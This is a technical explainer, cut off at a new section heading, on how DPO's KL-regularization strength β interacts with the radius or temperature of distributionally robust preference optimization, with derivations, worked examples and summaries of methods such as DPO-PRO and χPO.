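# Setting the ambiguity radius and the KL-regularization strength together in robust preference optimization

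## The two settings and the losses they enter

Preference optimization is a stage of training that makes a language model more likely to give the answers people prefer. It usually follows pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response someone preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one method of learning from these comparisons. Its main setting, β, controls how far the trained model moves from a fixed reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one.

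Preference comparisons collected in one place and time may be a poor guide to what later users want. Robust versions of DPO try to allow for this. Besides the KL-regularization strength, they have a second setting, a radius ρ or a temperature τ, that controls how much change to allow for. Both settings act through the loss on each preference pair, so changing one can alter the other's effect.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

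A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The labels often come from people, but not always. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO. For one experiment in that paper, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings and scored them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening.

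Learning from pairs requires an assumption about where the labels come from. DPO takes over the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability. The model also treats labels as random, so when the better response has a reward higher by 1, about 27% of labels will favour the other response even if no labeller makes a mistake.

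The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for straying. Write π for the trained model and π₀ for the reference model. The objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that it keeps the model near the responses on which the reward estimates are accurate and preserves some variety in its responses.

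This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*. The best model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and a larger β makes the scaling gentler. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 0.5 the optimum favours the better one by about 7 to 1, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000 to 1.

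DPO runs this solution backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can realistically compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is the log-ratio difference,

h = log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)],

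which measures how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The Bradley-Terry probability of the label becomes σ(βh), and DPO minimizes its negative logarithm:

loss = −log σ(βh) = log(1 + e^(−βh)).

The product m = βh is the margin. A large positive margin means the model strongly agrees with the label, and the loss is close to zero. A large negative margin gives a loss of roughly −m. Training normally starts from the reference model, where h is 0 for every pair and every loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

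This loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. With a larger β, the model moves less to express a given preference. Fitting a 73% preference takes a margin of 1, which means h = 10 at β = 0.1 and h = 2 at β = 0.5.

The DPO gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive pushes the likelihood of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down with strength β · σ(−m), so a pair that the model orders wrongly counts for more in the update than one it orders correctly. This happens even in plain DPO, where every pair has equal weight in the average loss, and robust weights apply in addition to this effect.

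### Minimizing the worst loss over a set of distributions

Plain DPO minimizes the average loss over the training pairs, which is sensible if the training pairs resemble what comes later. Distributionally robust optimization drops that condition. Its usual starting point, according to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, is a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In place of one distribution of the data, the method takes a whole collection of them, the ambiguity set, and looks for the decision whose expected loss is lowest under the least favourable member. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this to the DPO loss:

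minimize over the model, the maximum over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, of the average DPO loss under Q.

Here P is the distribution of the training pairs, D is some distance between distributions, and the radius ρ determines the size of the ambiguity set. If D is a distance such as KL and ρ is zero, the set contains only P and the loss reduces to plain DPO.

The choice of distance matters as much as the radius, and a KL radius of 0.1 and a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 have no common unit. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same item. Optimal-transport distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, measure how much work it would take to move probability from one place to another, which Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, liken to reshaping one pile of sand into another. That work depends on the choice of ground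 cost, which for preference data means deciding how far apart two prompts or two responses are. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the set, and not only its radius, defines the shift a method protects against.

A KL set around the training data contains only reweightings of pairs already in the data, because the divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to a pair that has zero probability under P. If the training pairs contain no medical questions, no KL radius will add them. Some robust versions of DPO let the labels change while the prompts and responses stay fixed (label robustness), and others change how much each pair counts (pair reweighting).

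ρ and β both make training more cautious, and both may use a KL divergence, but they guard against different errors. β multiplies a KL term that compares two models by the responses they give, and a large β guards against trusting the learned reward too far from the reference model. ρ limits the KL divergence between two collections of preference pairs, and a large ρ guards against doing badly on some part of the data that may become common later. A developer can use either without the other. A model trained with a high β and no radius stays close to its reference model and fits the average pair, while a low β and a large radius can move the model far from its reference to fit a few difficult pairs.

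### The KL dual and its exponential weights

Searching over all distributions in a set sounds hopeless for a language model, but with KL divergence the inner maximization has a closed form. Suppose there are n training pairs with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, and let wᵢ be the weight on pair i. The problem is to choose weights that add up to one and make Σ wᵢℓᵢ as large as possible, while their divergence from equal weights, Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ), stays within ρ. Attach a price τ to each unit of divergence. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives ℓᵢ − τ(log(n wᵢ) + 1) + c = 0, where c is the same constant for every pair. Solving for the weight,

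wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ).

The worst distribution weights each pair by the exponential of its loss divided by τ. Putting these weights back into the problem leaves a minimization over a single number, the KL dual:

worst expected loss = infimum over τ > 0 of τρ + τ log E[exp(loss/τ)],

where E is the plain average over the training pairs. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved this for general distributions, on the condition that very large losses are sufficiently rare. A finite list of losses always meets the condition. Xu and colleagues restate the result for the DPO loss, assuming that the loss has an upper bound.

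The dual variable τ is the robustness temperature. The weights are nearly equal when τ is high, and the pairs with the highest losses get almost all the weight when it is low. Differentiating the dual with respect to τ shows that, at the best τ, the weights' divergence from equal weights is exactly the radius ρ. A method can therefore fix ρ and solve for τ, or fix τ and accept the resulting divergence as the implied radius. Fixing τ replaces the hard limit on divergence with a penalty. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) gives the same exponential weights for the penalty version, again confined to the original data points.

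*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the multiplier and the worst-case weights as the radius shrinks. For KL divergence, the derivation implies that, at small radii, the temperature τ is approximately the standard deviation of the losses divided by √(2ρ). At a fixed radius, τ is therefore higher when the losses are more spread out. β affects that spread because the margin is β times h.

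Hu and Hong show that the radius also has a ceiling, above which the best temperature is zero and the worst-case distribution can put all its weight on the highest loss. For n equally weighted pairs with a single worst one, this ceiling is log n, or about 4.16 for a batch of 64.

One more quantity helps in reading any set of weights. The effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is how *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) expresses the number of units that a weighted regression meaningfully uses. Kish introduced it in 1965, *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025) recounts, to measure the precision lost to unequal weights. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the two extremes: it equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal, and it drops toward 1 when a single weight dominates. It depends on the weights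 alone, so it cannot show whether the pairs that dominate are informative or simply mislabelled.

### Four pairs worked through

The numbers below are invented, except for β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The values of h can be large because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a change of 0.1 per token over 300 tokens adds up to 30. The model agrees with the label on pairs A, B and C, and disagrees on pair D.

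| Pair | h | Margin m = 0.1h | Loss | Weight at τ = 5 | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.229 | 0.061 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.242 | 0.103 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.296 | 0.764 |

The weights are easy to check by hand, because exp(loss/τ) equals (1 + e^(−m))^(1/τ), which at τ = 0.5 is the square of 1 + e^(−m). This is 3.718² = 13.83 for pair D, and 1.10, 1.29 and 1.87 for the other three pairs. The total is 18.09, so pair D's weight is 13.83/18.09 = 0.764.

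At τ = 5, the robust version is close to plain DPO. The effective sample size is 3.96 out of 4, the implied radius is 0.0055, and the weighted loss is 0.505, compared with a plain average of 0.451. At τ = 0.5, the effective sample size falls to 1.66, the implied radius rises to 0.588, and the weighted loss is 1.048. The dual gives the same loss: with ρ = 0.588, the minimizing temperature is 0.5, and τρ + τ log E[exp(loss/τ)] = 0.294 + 0.754 = 1.048. The rule of thumb for small radii still gives a temperature of 0.47, although this radius is well outside its proper range.

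Pair D accounts for 63% of the gradient in plain DPO, counting only the factor σ(−m) and ignoring how strongly each pair's h responds to the model's parameters. The robust weights raise that share to 68% at τ = 5 and 93% at τ = 0.5. Whether this is desirable depends on why D has a high loss. D may represent a group of users whom the training data neglect, or its label may be a plain error or one of the contrary labels that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The exponential weights depend only on the size of the loss, so they don't distinguish these cases, and Dong lists systematically wrong preference labels among the limitations of robust DPO.

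The reference model's h is 0 on every pair, so its loss is 0.693 however the pairs are weighted. The trained model has a lower loss than this on the plain average and at τ = 5, but at τ = 0.5 its weighted loss is higher, at 1.048. Training can lower that loss by raising the margin on D. If D conflicts with the other pairs, so that the model cannot raise one margin without lowering the others, training can also lower the loss by shrinking all four margins toward zero. Shrinking the margins moves the model back toward the reference, much as a larger β would, although the robust term does not include the distance between the two models.

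## Choosing β: how far to trust the reference model

β sets an exchange rate between reward and distance from the reference model. The optimal model scales the reference model's probability for each response in proportion to exp(r/β). As β grows without limit, the optimum becomes the reference model itself. As β approaches zero, the optimum gives all its probability to the highest-reward response that the reference model can produce at all, even one that it almost never produces.

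Choosing β means deciding how far a reward learned from preference pairs can move the policy away from the reference model. The best choice depends on whether the reward or the reference model is more likely to be wrong, and for which responses.

### What β does in a real training run

The exponential formula describes a model that has fitted the rewards exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an exact fit requires many labels for the same two responses, some in each direction, so that the loss is lowest at a finite h. A typical dataset has only one label per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling however large h becomes. Labels on similar pairs may limit this growth, but the final value of h depends a good deal on when training stops.

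β enters this process in two places, because the push on h has strength β · σ(−βh). The β in front scales the push. Training starts at h = 0, where the push is β/2, so halving β halves it. The β inside the sigmoid sets the h at which the loss flattens. At a margin of 3, the push has dropped to about a tenth of its starting strength, and a margin of 3 means h = 6 at β = 0.5, h = 30 at β = 0.1 and h = 300 at β = 0.01. A small β pushes weakly, but keeps pushing for longer.

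*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured both effects by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HelpSteer3, a public human preference dataset. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, so each step was proportional to the gradient. At the first step, the gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. As β increased, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference rose and then fell. The model hardly moved from the reference at the smallest values of β, and the divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

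A simple threshold accounts for this. Suppose a pair stops moving once the push on it falls below some small number t. Setting β · σ(−βh) equal to t and solving for h gives

h = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1).

If β is below 2t, the initial push is under the threshold and the model stays at the reference. The final h is largest when β is about 4.6t and declines as β increases further. Kruzhilov estimated t at about 0.0006, which puts the peak near β = 0.003. The usual rule that a lower β allows more movement held only above that value. The threshold combines the effects of gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps, so its value is specific to these runs.

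With plain gradient descent, changing β also changes the learning speed, so the learning rate needs retuning. Most developers will not meet this problem at ordinary settings, because they train with Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor of β cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is effective for β between 0.01 and 0.2. It failed in Adam runs with β at or below 0.000001, where the loss stayed near log 2 throughout. With Adam and an ordinary β, the setting mainly determines where the loss flattens.

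Whatever the optimizer, the DPO loss depends on β and h only through their product, so two models can have the same loss but be at very different distances from the reference. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, differed by about 14 percentage points. A developer therefore can't choose β by finding the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs. One remedy is to compute the held-out loss with β = 1 for every run, whatever β was used in training. Kruzhilov also proposes dividing the training loss by β and subtracting a constant, which doesn't change the optimum.

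### Values in common use

The customary values of β are 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summarization. To match earlier DPO work, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie et al., 2024) used 0.1 on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and 0.5 on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. However, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) treats β = 0.05 with one pass through the data as the standard set-up for TL;DR.

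Sweeps don't support the customary values of β either. In *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a way of weighting individual tokens, plain DPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was highest at a β of around 0.02 and fell sharply at smaller values. Wu and colleagues also use 0.01, but for film reviews with a deliberately damaged reference model, so it is a poor default.

The best β likely depends on the data, because when labellers are inconsistent, a 60% preference may reflect a large difference in reward. Kruzhilov shows that the β in the DPO loss is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the noise scale of the labels. Preference pairs alone cannot separate these two numbers, so the same β can represent a strong penalty with noisy labels or a weak penalty with consistent ones.

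### A larger β as a hedge against reward errors

Two groups have described the KL penalty as a form of robustness, and they appear to recommend opposite settings. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) rewrite the penalized objective as a game. One player chooses the model, and an imagined adversary then changes the rewards to make that model look as bad as possible. Their β is the inverse of DPO's. In DPO's notation, the KL-penalized objective equals

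maximize over π, the minimum over Δ, of E[r(y) − Δ(y)] for responses drawn from π,

where Δ(y) is the amount that the adversary takes off the reward of response y. The adversary has to respect a budget: the average of exp(Δ(y)/β) over the reference model's responses may not exceed 1. A larger β loosens this budget and so covers larger errors in the reward.

For a given model π, the worst reward change within the adversary's budget subtracts Δ(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward of each response y. This lowers the reward of responses that training has made more likely and raises the reward of those it has made less likely. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model π₀ and have rewards 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the optimal model gives the better response 88% of the time, and the worst change lowers that response's reward by 0.28, bringing both rewards to 0.72. At β =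 0.1, the optimal model gives the better response more than 99.99% of the time, and the worst change lowers that response's reward by only 0.07, bringing both to 0.93.

A larger β protects against more errors in the reward function but lowers the guaranteed score. Under any reward function within the budget, the model scores at least the value of the penalized objective, which is 0.72 at β = 0.5 and 0.93 at β = 0.1.

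The budget also stops the adversary from lowering the reward of any single response y by more than β · log(1/π₀(y)). This limit is higher for responses that the reference model rarely gives, but it grows only logarithmically as they become rarer.

Brekelmans and colleagues proved their result for reinforcement learning with a given reward and illustrated it on small problems, including a grid world. DPO has no separate reward function and shares the objective only through its derivation. The guarantee carries over to a DPO model that has fitted its implicit reward, but a model whose training stopped early may not have reached that point.

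### A smaller β as a wider search

Wu and colleagues call DPO implicitly robust and draw the opposite conclusion about β. They start from a constraint in place of a penalty:

maximize E[r(y)] for responses drawn from π, subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ η.

The number η is a radius, but unlike ρ it limits the distance between two models. Solving the constrained problem introduces a multiplier that plays the part of β, and a lemma that they take from earlier work relates the two:

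β = √(Var(r)/(2η)),

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the reference model's responses. With a variance of 1 and η = 8, β = √(1/16) = 0.25. Raising η to 50 lowers β to 0.1. A smaller β therefore means a larger radius, and Wu and colleagues argue that a noisier reference model needs one.

The formula is the small-radius rule for the robustness temperature, with rewards in place of losses, and it has the same limits. It is exact if rewards have a normal distribution under the reference model. With variance 1 and β = 0.25, the optimal model's average reward is 4 higher than the reference model's, and the KL divergence is exactly 8. The formula can fail badly for other rewards. If the reference model chooses equally between two responses with rewards 1 and −1, the variance is again 1, but no distribution over those two responses has a KL divergence above log 2 (about 0.69). A radius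 of 8 therefore imposes no limit and corresponds to no positive β. In DPO, a developer knows neither the reward variance nor the right radius η, so the formula is more useful for showing that a larger radius means a smaller β than for choosing a value of β.

The larger problem is with the word "robust". The maximization in distributionally robust optimization finds the least favourable distribution, but here it finds the best case, the model with the highest reward inside the ball. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, where they describe the maximization as a search around the reference model for maximal reward. Nothing in the problem makes the reward less favourable, so a larger η lets the model follow the reward more freely without protecting against errors in it.

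The two accounts lead to the same exponential formula for the optimal model, but Brekelmans and colleagues allow for error in the reward, while Wu and colleagues allow for error in the reference model.

### Damaged reference models and flipped labels

Wu and colleagues' experiments, which damaged the reference model but left the DPO preference pairs unchanged, fit this interpretation. In the film-review task, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on a mixture of good reviews and text from a copy that had not been fine-tuned. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. When all the fine-tuning text came from that copy, models trained with β = 0.01 did better than models trained with β = 0.1. In a comparison at β = 0.1, the model with the damaged reference earned less reward at a given KL divergence, until the divergence passed about 10 and the two models' rewards converged.

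The dialogue experiments used the open model Pythia-2.8B and replaced a share of the preferred responses in the supervised stage with the rejected ones. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers against the preferred responses in the dataset. The best β fell as the share of replaced responses rose.

In both tasks, the labels in the DPO stage were as good as before, so lowering β gave them more influence relative to the less reliable reference model. The results are good evidence that a bad reference model calls for a smaller β, but not that a smaller β protects against errors in the preference data.

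Wu and colleagues tested that separately by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. With 40% of the pairs swapped, lowering β did not restore the model's clean-data performance. At β = 0.1, swapping 10% or 30% of the pairs also made the KL divergence grow more slowly over one pass through the data.

A possible explanation follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 73% of the original labels favour a response. If 40% of the labels are then flipped at random, about 55% favour it, and the fitted margin drops from 1 to 0.19. At β = 0.1, the fitted h drops from 10 to 1.9. Lowering β to about 0.019 would bring h back to 10, but it would also magnify chance imbalances among the flipped labels by the same factor, because changing β does not separate wrong labels from correct ones. Dr. DPO addresses the problem with a second setting, β′, which reweights the pairs.

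β therefore responds to two different errors, in opposite directions. A smaller β helps when the reference model is worse than the preference pairs could make it. A larger β helps when the learned reward is unreliable, for example because the labels are few or because training has reached responses that the data barely cover. If the reference model and the labels are both poor, any change in β makes one of the problems worse. Improving the reference model first avoids this conflict. Rafailov and colleagues do something similar when the model that generated the responses is unavailable: they fine-tune a new reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO.

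### When a KL penalty is too weak

A larger β may still fail to protect against a bad reward. By 2024, researchers had noticed that models trained with DPO can get worse as they train longer and drift from the reference, a problem called overoptimization. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is partly responsible, because it penalizes a model too little for making a rare response common.

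The example has one prompt and four responses. The reference model gives a safe response, with reward 1/2, half of the time. It gives each of two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of training pairs. The fourth response has reward 0 and takes the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The fitted reward may then favour the wrong one, because the pairs contain no information about which is better.

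For n = 10 and β = 0.1, the formulas show that DPO's optimum gives the wrong rare response 94% of the probability and earns an average true reward of 0.03. The reference model earns 0.30, and always giving the safe response would earn 0.50. At β = 0.5, DPO earns about 0.33, only slightly more than the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from overoptimization does not shrink with more data when β is at most 1/(2 log n). They use a larger construction to extend the failure to every β.

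The failure happens because the adversary's budget is too small. The wrong rare response has a reference probability of 0.05, so at β = 0.1 the KL penalty protects against an error of at most 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30 in its reward, but the actual error is 1. Covering that error would take a β of at least 0.33, which would also keep the model closer to the reference on responses whose rewards it has estimated well.

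χPO replaces the KL penalty with one based mainly on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes the ratio π/π₀ itself rather than its logarithm. In the loss, π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) replaces log(π/π₀) for each response, with clipping because the ratio can become enormous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. The corresponding limit for χPO is about 11, up to a constant. In the example, χPO earns 0.36 at β = 0.1 and about 0.33 at β = 0.5. Its advantage over KL at n = 10 is large when β is small and absent when β is large. In theory, the advantage should increase with n, because χPO can shrink β in proportion to 1/√n without overoptimizing.

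Huang and colleagues then trained Pythia-1b on TL;DR with both methods. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the win rates below are averages over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

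χPO was much more forgiving of a low β or of long training. At its best setting it was no better than DPO at its best, since 56.5% and 55.8% are within the margin of error. The experiment tried only two values of β, both at the low end, so it cannot show how DPO would have done over four passes with β at 0.1 or 0.5.

Other results complicate the case for changing the divergence, although none is a direct reply. Wu and colleagues compared several divergences on dialogue data. At β = 0.1, three members of the α-divergence family had win rates of 41% to 45%, against 54% for KL. With β tuned separately for each divergence, the three reached 55% to 58%, and KL reached 55%. The tuned values for the α-divergences were between 0.000001 and 0.0001. β evidently has no common scale across divergences, so a comparison at a shared β may favor one method over another. Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning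 matters more than the choice of divergence, but they did not test chi-squared, and the best α-divergence still beat KL by 3 points after tuning.

*GAW-PO* keeps DPO's β but weights tokens differently, and its models kept improving as β fell to 0.002, well past the point where plain DPO collapsed. If changing the token weights is enough to prevent the collapse, then a different cause, harmful updates to particular tokens, may account for part of the damage at low β. A stronger penalty on distance from the reference model would then be only one way to limit that damage.

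The best β for χPO can't be set from theory alone either. Huang and colleagues show that a best value exists but note that it depends on quantities nobody can compute from the preference data, including the true reward of each candidate model. They also give a setting proportional to 1/√n that doesn't require these quantities but has a weaker guarantee.

### Letting β vary

A single β must serve both easy and hard pairs, so several papers let it vary. An early example, *β-DPO* (2024), adjusts β for each batch according to its data quality. *MixDPO* (2026) argues that such methods still treat preference strength as fixed, and models it as a random variable that differs across a population. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives every pair its own β, based on the kind of preference the pair expresses and how reliable its label seems. *Se-DPO* (2026) sets β for each token, and a smaller β lets the model move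 further from the reference at that position.

A second group keeps β fixed and changes the updates. *AdaDPO* (2026) balances the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses. At both β = 0.05 and β = 0.01, it had a lower evaluation loss than DPO and ranked held-out pairs more accurately. Both methods used one fixed learning rate, so it is unclear how much of the gap retuning DPO would close.

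These methods make the usual choice of β less critical, but they make it harder to add a second setting for robustness. Giving each pair its own β already reweights the data, because each pair's gradient is weighted by β · σ(−βh). Adam cancels a factor shared by all pairs, but not the differences between them.

The losses also stop being comparable when β varies between pairs. If the model disagrees with the label equally strongly on two pairs, with h = −10, the loss is 1.31 for a pair with β = 0.1 and 0.97 for a pair with β = 0.05. A robust method that weights pairs by exp(loss/τ) with τ = 0.5 would give the first pair about twice the weight of the second, purely because of its β. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in training, but they are reason enough to use one β for all pairs when testing what a radius or temperature adds.

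## Adding a radius for uncertain labels

The narrowest kind of radius protects only against uncertain labels, so only the probability that one response beats the other can vary. With a single β for every pair, the best log-ratio difference then has a short formula containing both β and the radius, so a developer can work out their joint effect by hand.

### The worst label inside a chi-squared ball

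Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduce DPO-PRO in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. The method needs a soft label q for each pair, the probability that response y₁ is preferred to y₂, but most datasets record only a winner. The paper suggests estimating q by averaging several annotators' votes, asking a language model to judge the same pair repeatedly, using the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

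Let m = βh be the margin for y₁ over y₂. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) if y₁ wins and log(1 + e^m) if y₂ wins, and soft-label DPO averages the two with weights q and 1 − q. DPO-PRO replaces q with the worst probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The left side is the chi-squared divergence between two distributions over two outcomes. Since q(1 − q) is the variance of a single yes-or-no label, the ball extends √ρ standard deviations on either side of q. If q is the average of k independent votes, a radius of ρ = 1/k extends the ball one standard error on either side, so under this interpretation ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ten votes.

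The average loss is linear in p, so the worst p is at an edge of the ball. With δ = √(ρq(1 − q)), it is q − δ if the model favours y₁ and q + δ if the model favours y₂, clipped to [0, 1]. For q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.126, so a model that favours y₁ trains against a label of 0.674 and one that favours y₂ trains against 0.926. Training can treat the worst p as a constant when computing the gradient, so the method adds almost no computation and needs no approximation.

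The two possible losses differ by exactly m, which gives the method a second form:

robust loss = soft-label DPO loss + δ · |m|.

When the cut-off applies, the coefficient is smaller than δ. Kim and colleagues interpret the extra term as a penalty on confidence. At ρ = 0.1, δ is 0.158 for an evenly split label and 0.069 for q = 0.95, so confident predictions are penalized most where the evidence is weakest. Since |m| = β|h|, the penalty also grows with β.

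When q is 0 or 1, δ is zero and the loss is the same as plain DPO, whatever the radius. (The divergence divides by zero there, so Kim and colleagues rewrite the constraint as (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q).) DPO-PRO is therefore identical to plain DPO on a dataset that records only which response won, and a sweep over ρ would show only random variation between runs. For such data, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the label 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε, for some small ε.

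### How ρ and β combine

Kim and colleagues do not work out which margin minimizes their loss. The derivation below is not in their paper, and none of their experiments tests it. It assumes that the model can fit each pair separately.

For q above one half and a positive margin, the robust loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − q + δ)m. Its derivative is σ(m) − (q − δ), which is zero when σ(m) = q − δ. Write logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) for the inverse of the sigmoid. The best margin is then logit(q − δ), and

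best h = logit(q − δ) / β,

provided that q − δ is above one half. Otherwise the best h is 0. Labels below one half give the same result with the two responses exchanged.

For q = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the best h is 13.9 without a radius and 7.2 with ρ = 0.1. Keeping ρ = 0.1 and doubling β to 0.2 lowers it to 3.6, about a quarter of 13.9. The table gives the same calculation for other labels.

| Label q | h at ρ = 0, β = 0.1 | h at ρ = 0.1, β = 0.1 | h at ρ = 0.1, β = 0.2 | Radius at which the best h reaches 0 |
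|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 1.78 |

β divides every h by the same factor, but the radius affects weak preferences more. Adding ρ = 0.1 divides h by 1.5 at q = 0.9, by 1.9 at q = 0.8 and by 3.8 at q = 0.7, and it removes the preference altogether at q = 0.6.

A lower β therefore can't undo the effect of a radius. At ρ = 0.1, β has to fall from 0.1 to 0.052 to bring the pair with q = 0.8 back to h = 13.9. The best h for the pair with q = 0.9 is then 27.2, up from its original 22.0, and for the pair with q = 0.7 it is 4.2, down from 8.5. The pair with q = 0.6 stays at 0. Compared with the model at ρ = 0 and β = 0.1, this one moves further from the reference on near-unanimous preferences and less on contested ones, which may be what the developer wants.

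### The radius at which a pair stops teaching

The best margin reaches zero when δ = q − ½, that is, at

ρ = (q − ½)² / (q(1 − q)).

This formula also follows from the DPO-PRO loss and does not appear in the paper. It gives 0.19 for q = 0.7 and 0.56 for q = 0.8. The formula does not contain β, so no choice of β can restore a preference that the radius has removed.

Solving the same equation for q shows that a radius of ρ removes all labels within ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ)) of one half. Kim and colleagues tried radii of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with β fixed at 0.25. By this formula, the best margin was zero for labels between 0.455 and 0.545 at the smallest radius, and between 0.349 and 0.651 at the largest.

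Such a pair still affects training because its gradient pushes the margin toward zero from either side. With q = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the worst label is 0.755 when the margin is just below zero and 0.445 when it is just above. If training on similar pairs raises the margin, this pair's gradient counteracts the increase.

The formula helps interpret Kim and colleagues' noise test, which mixed each label with its opposite by replacing q with q(1 − α) + (1 − q)α. At their highest noise level, α = 0.6, every mixed label lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the mixing has reversed the direction of each preference. A radius of 0.1 sets the best margin to zero for all of these labels, so the reference model already minimizes the loss on every pair. DPO-PRO had a higher reward-model win rate than plain DPO in this condition, but it may have done better because it stayed near the reference model, not because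 it learned more from the noisy labels.

The stopping radius also depends on how the developer produced q. If a reward model supplies a reward difference r, then q = σ(r), and the stopping radius is sinh²(r/2), or roughly r²/4 when r is small. A difference of 1 gives a stopping radius of 0.27. Doubling the scale of the reward model's scores raises the difference to 2 and the stopping radius to 1.38, although the reward model still ranks the responses the same way. A radius of 0.5 would therefore remove the preference on the original scale but keep it on the doubled one. ρ has a stable meaning only if the soft labels are calibrated, so that the stated preference holds for about 80% of pairs labeled 0.8.

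The stopping radius also depends on the divergence. Kim and colleagues note that a KL ball would also work, with a simple numerical search in place of the closed form. For KL, the worst label reaches one half at a radius of −½ log(4q(1 − q)), which is 0.09 for q = 0.7 and 0.22 for q = 0.8, less than half the chi-squared values.

### A radius for labels that record only a winner

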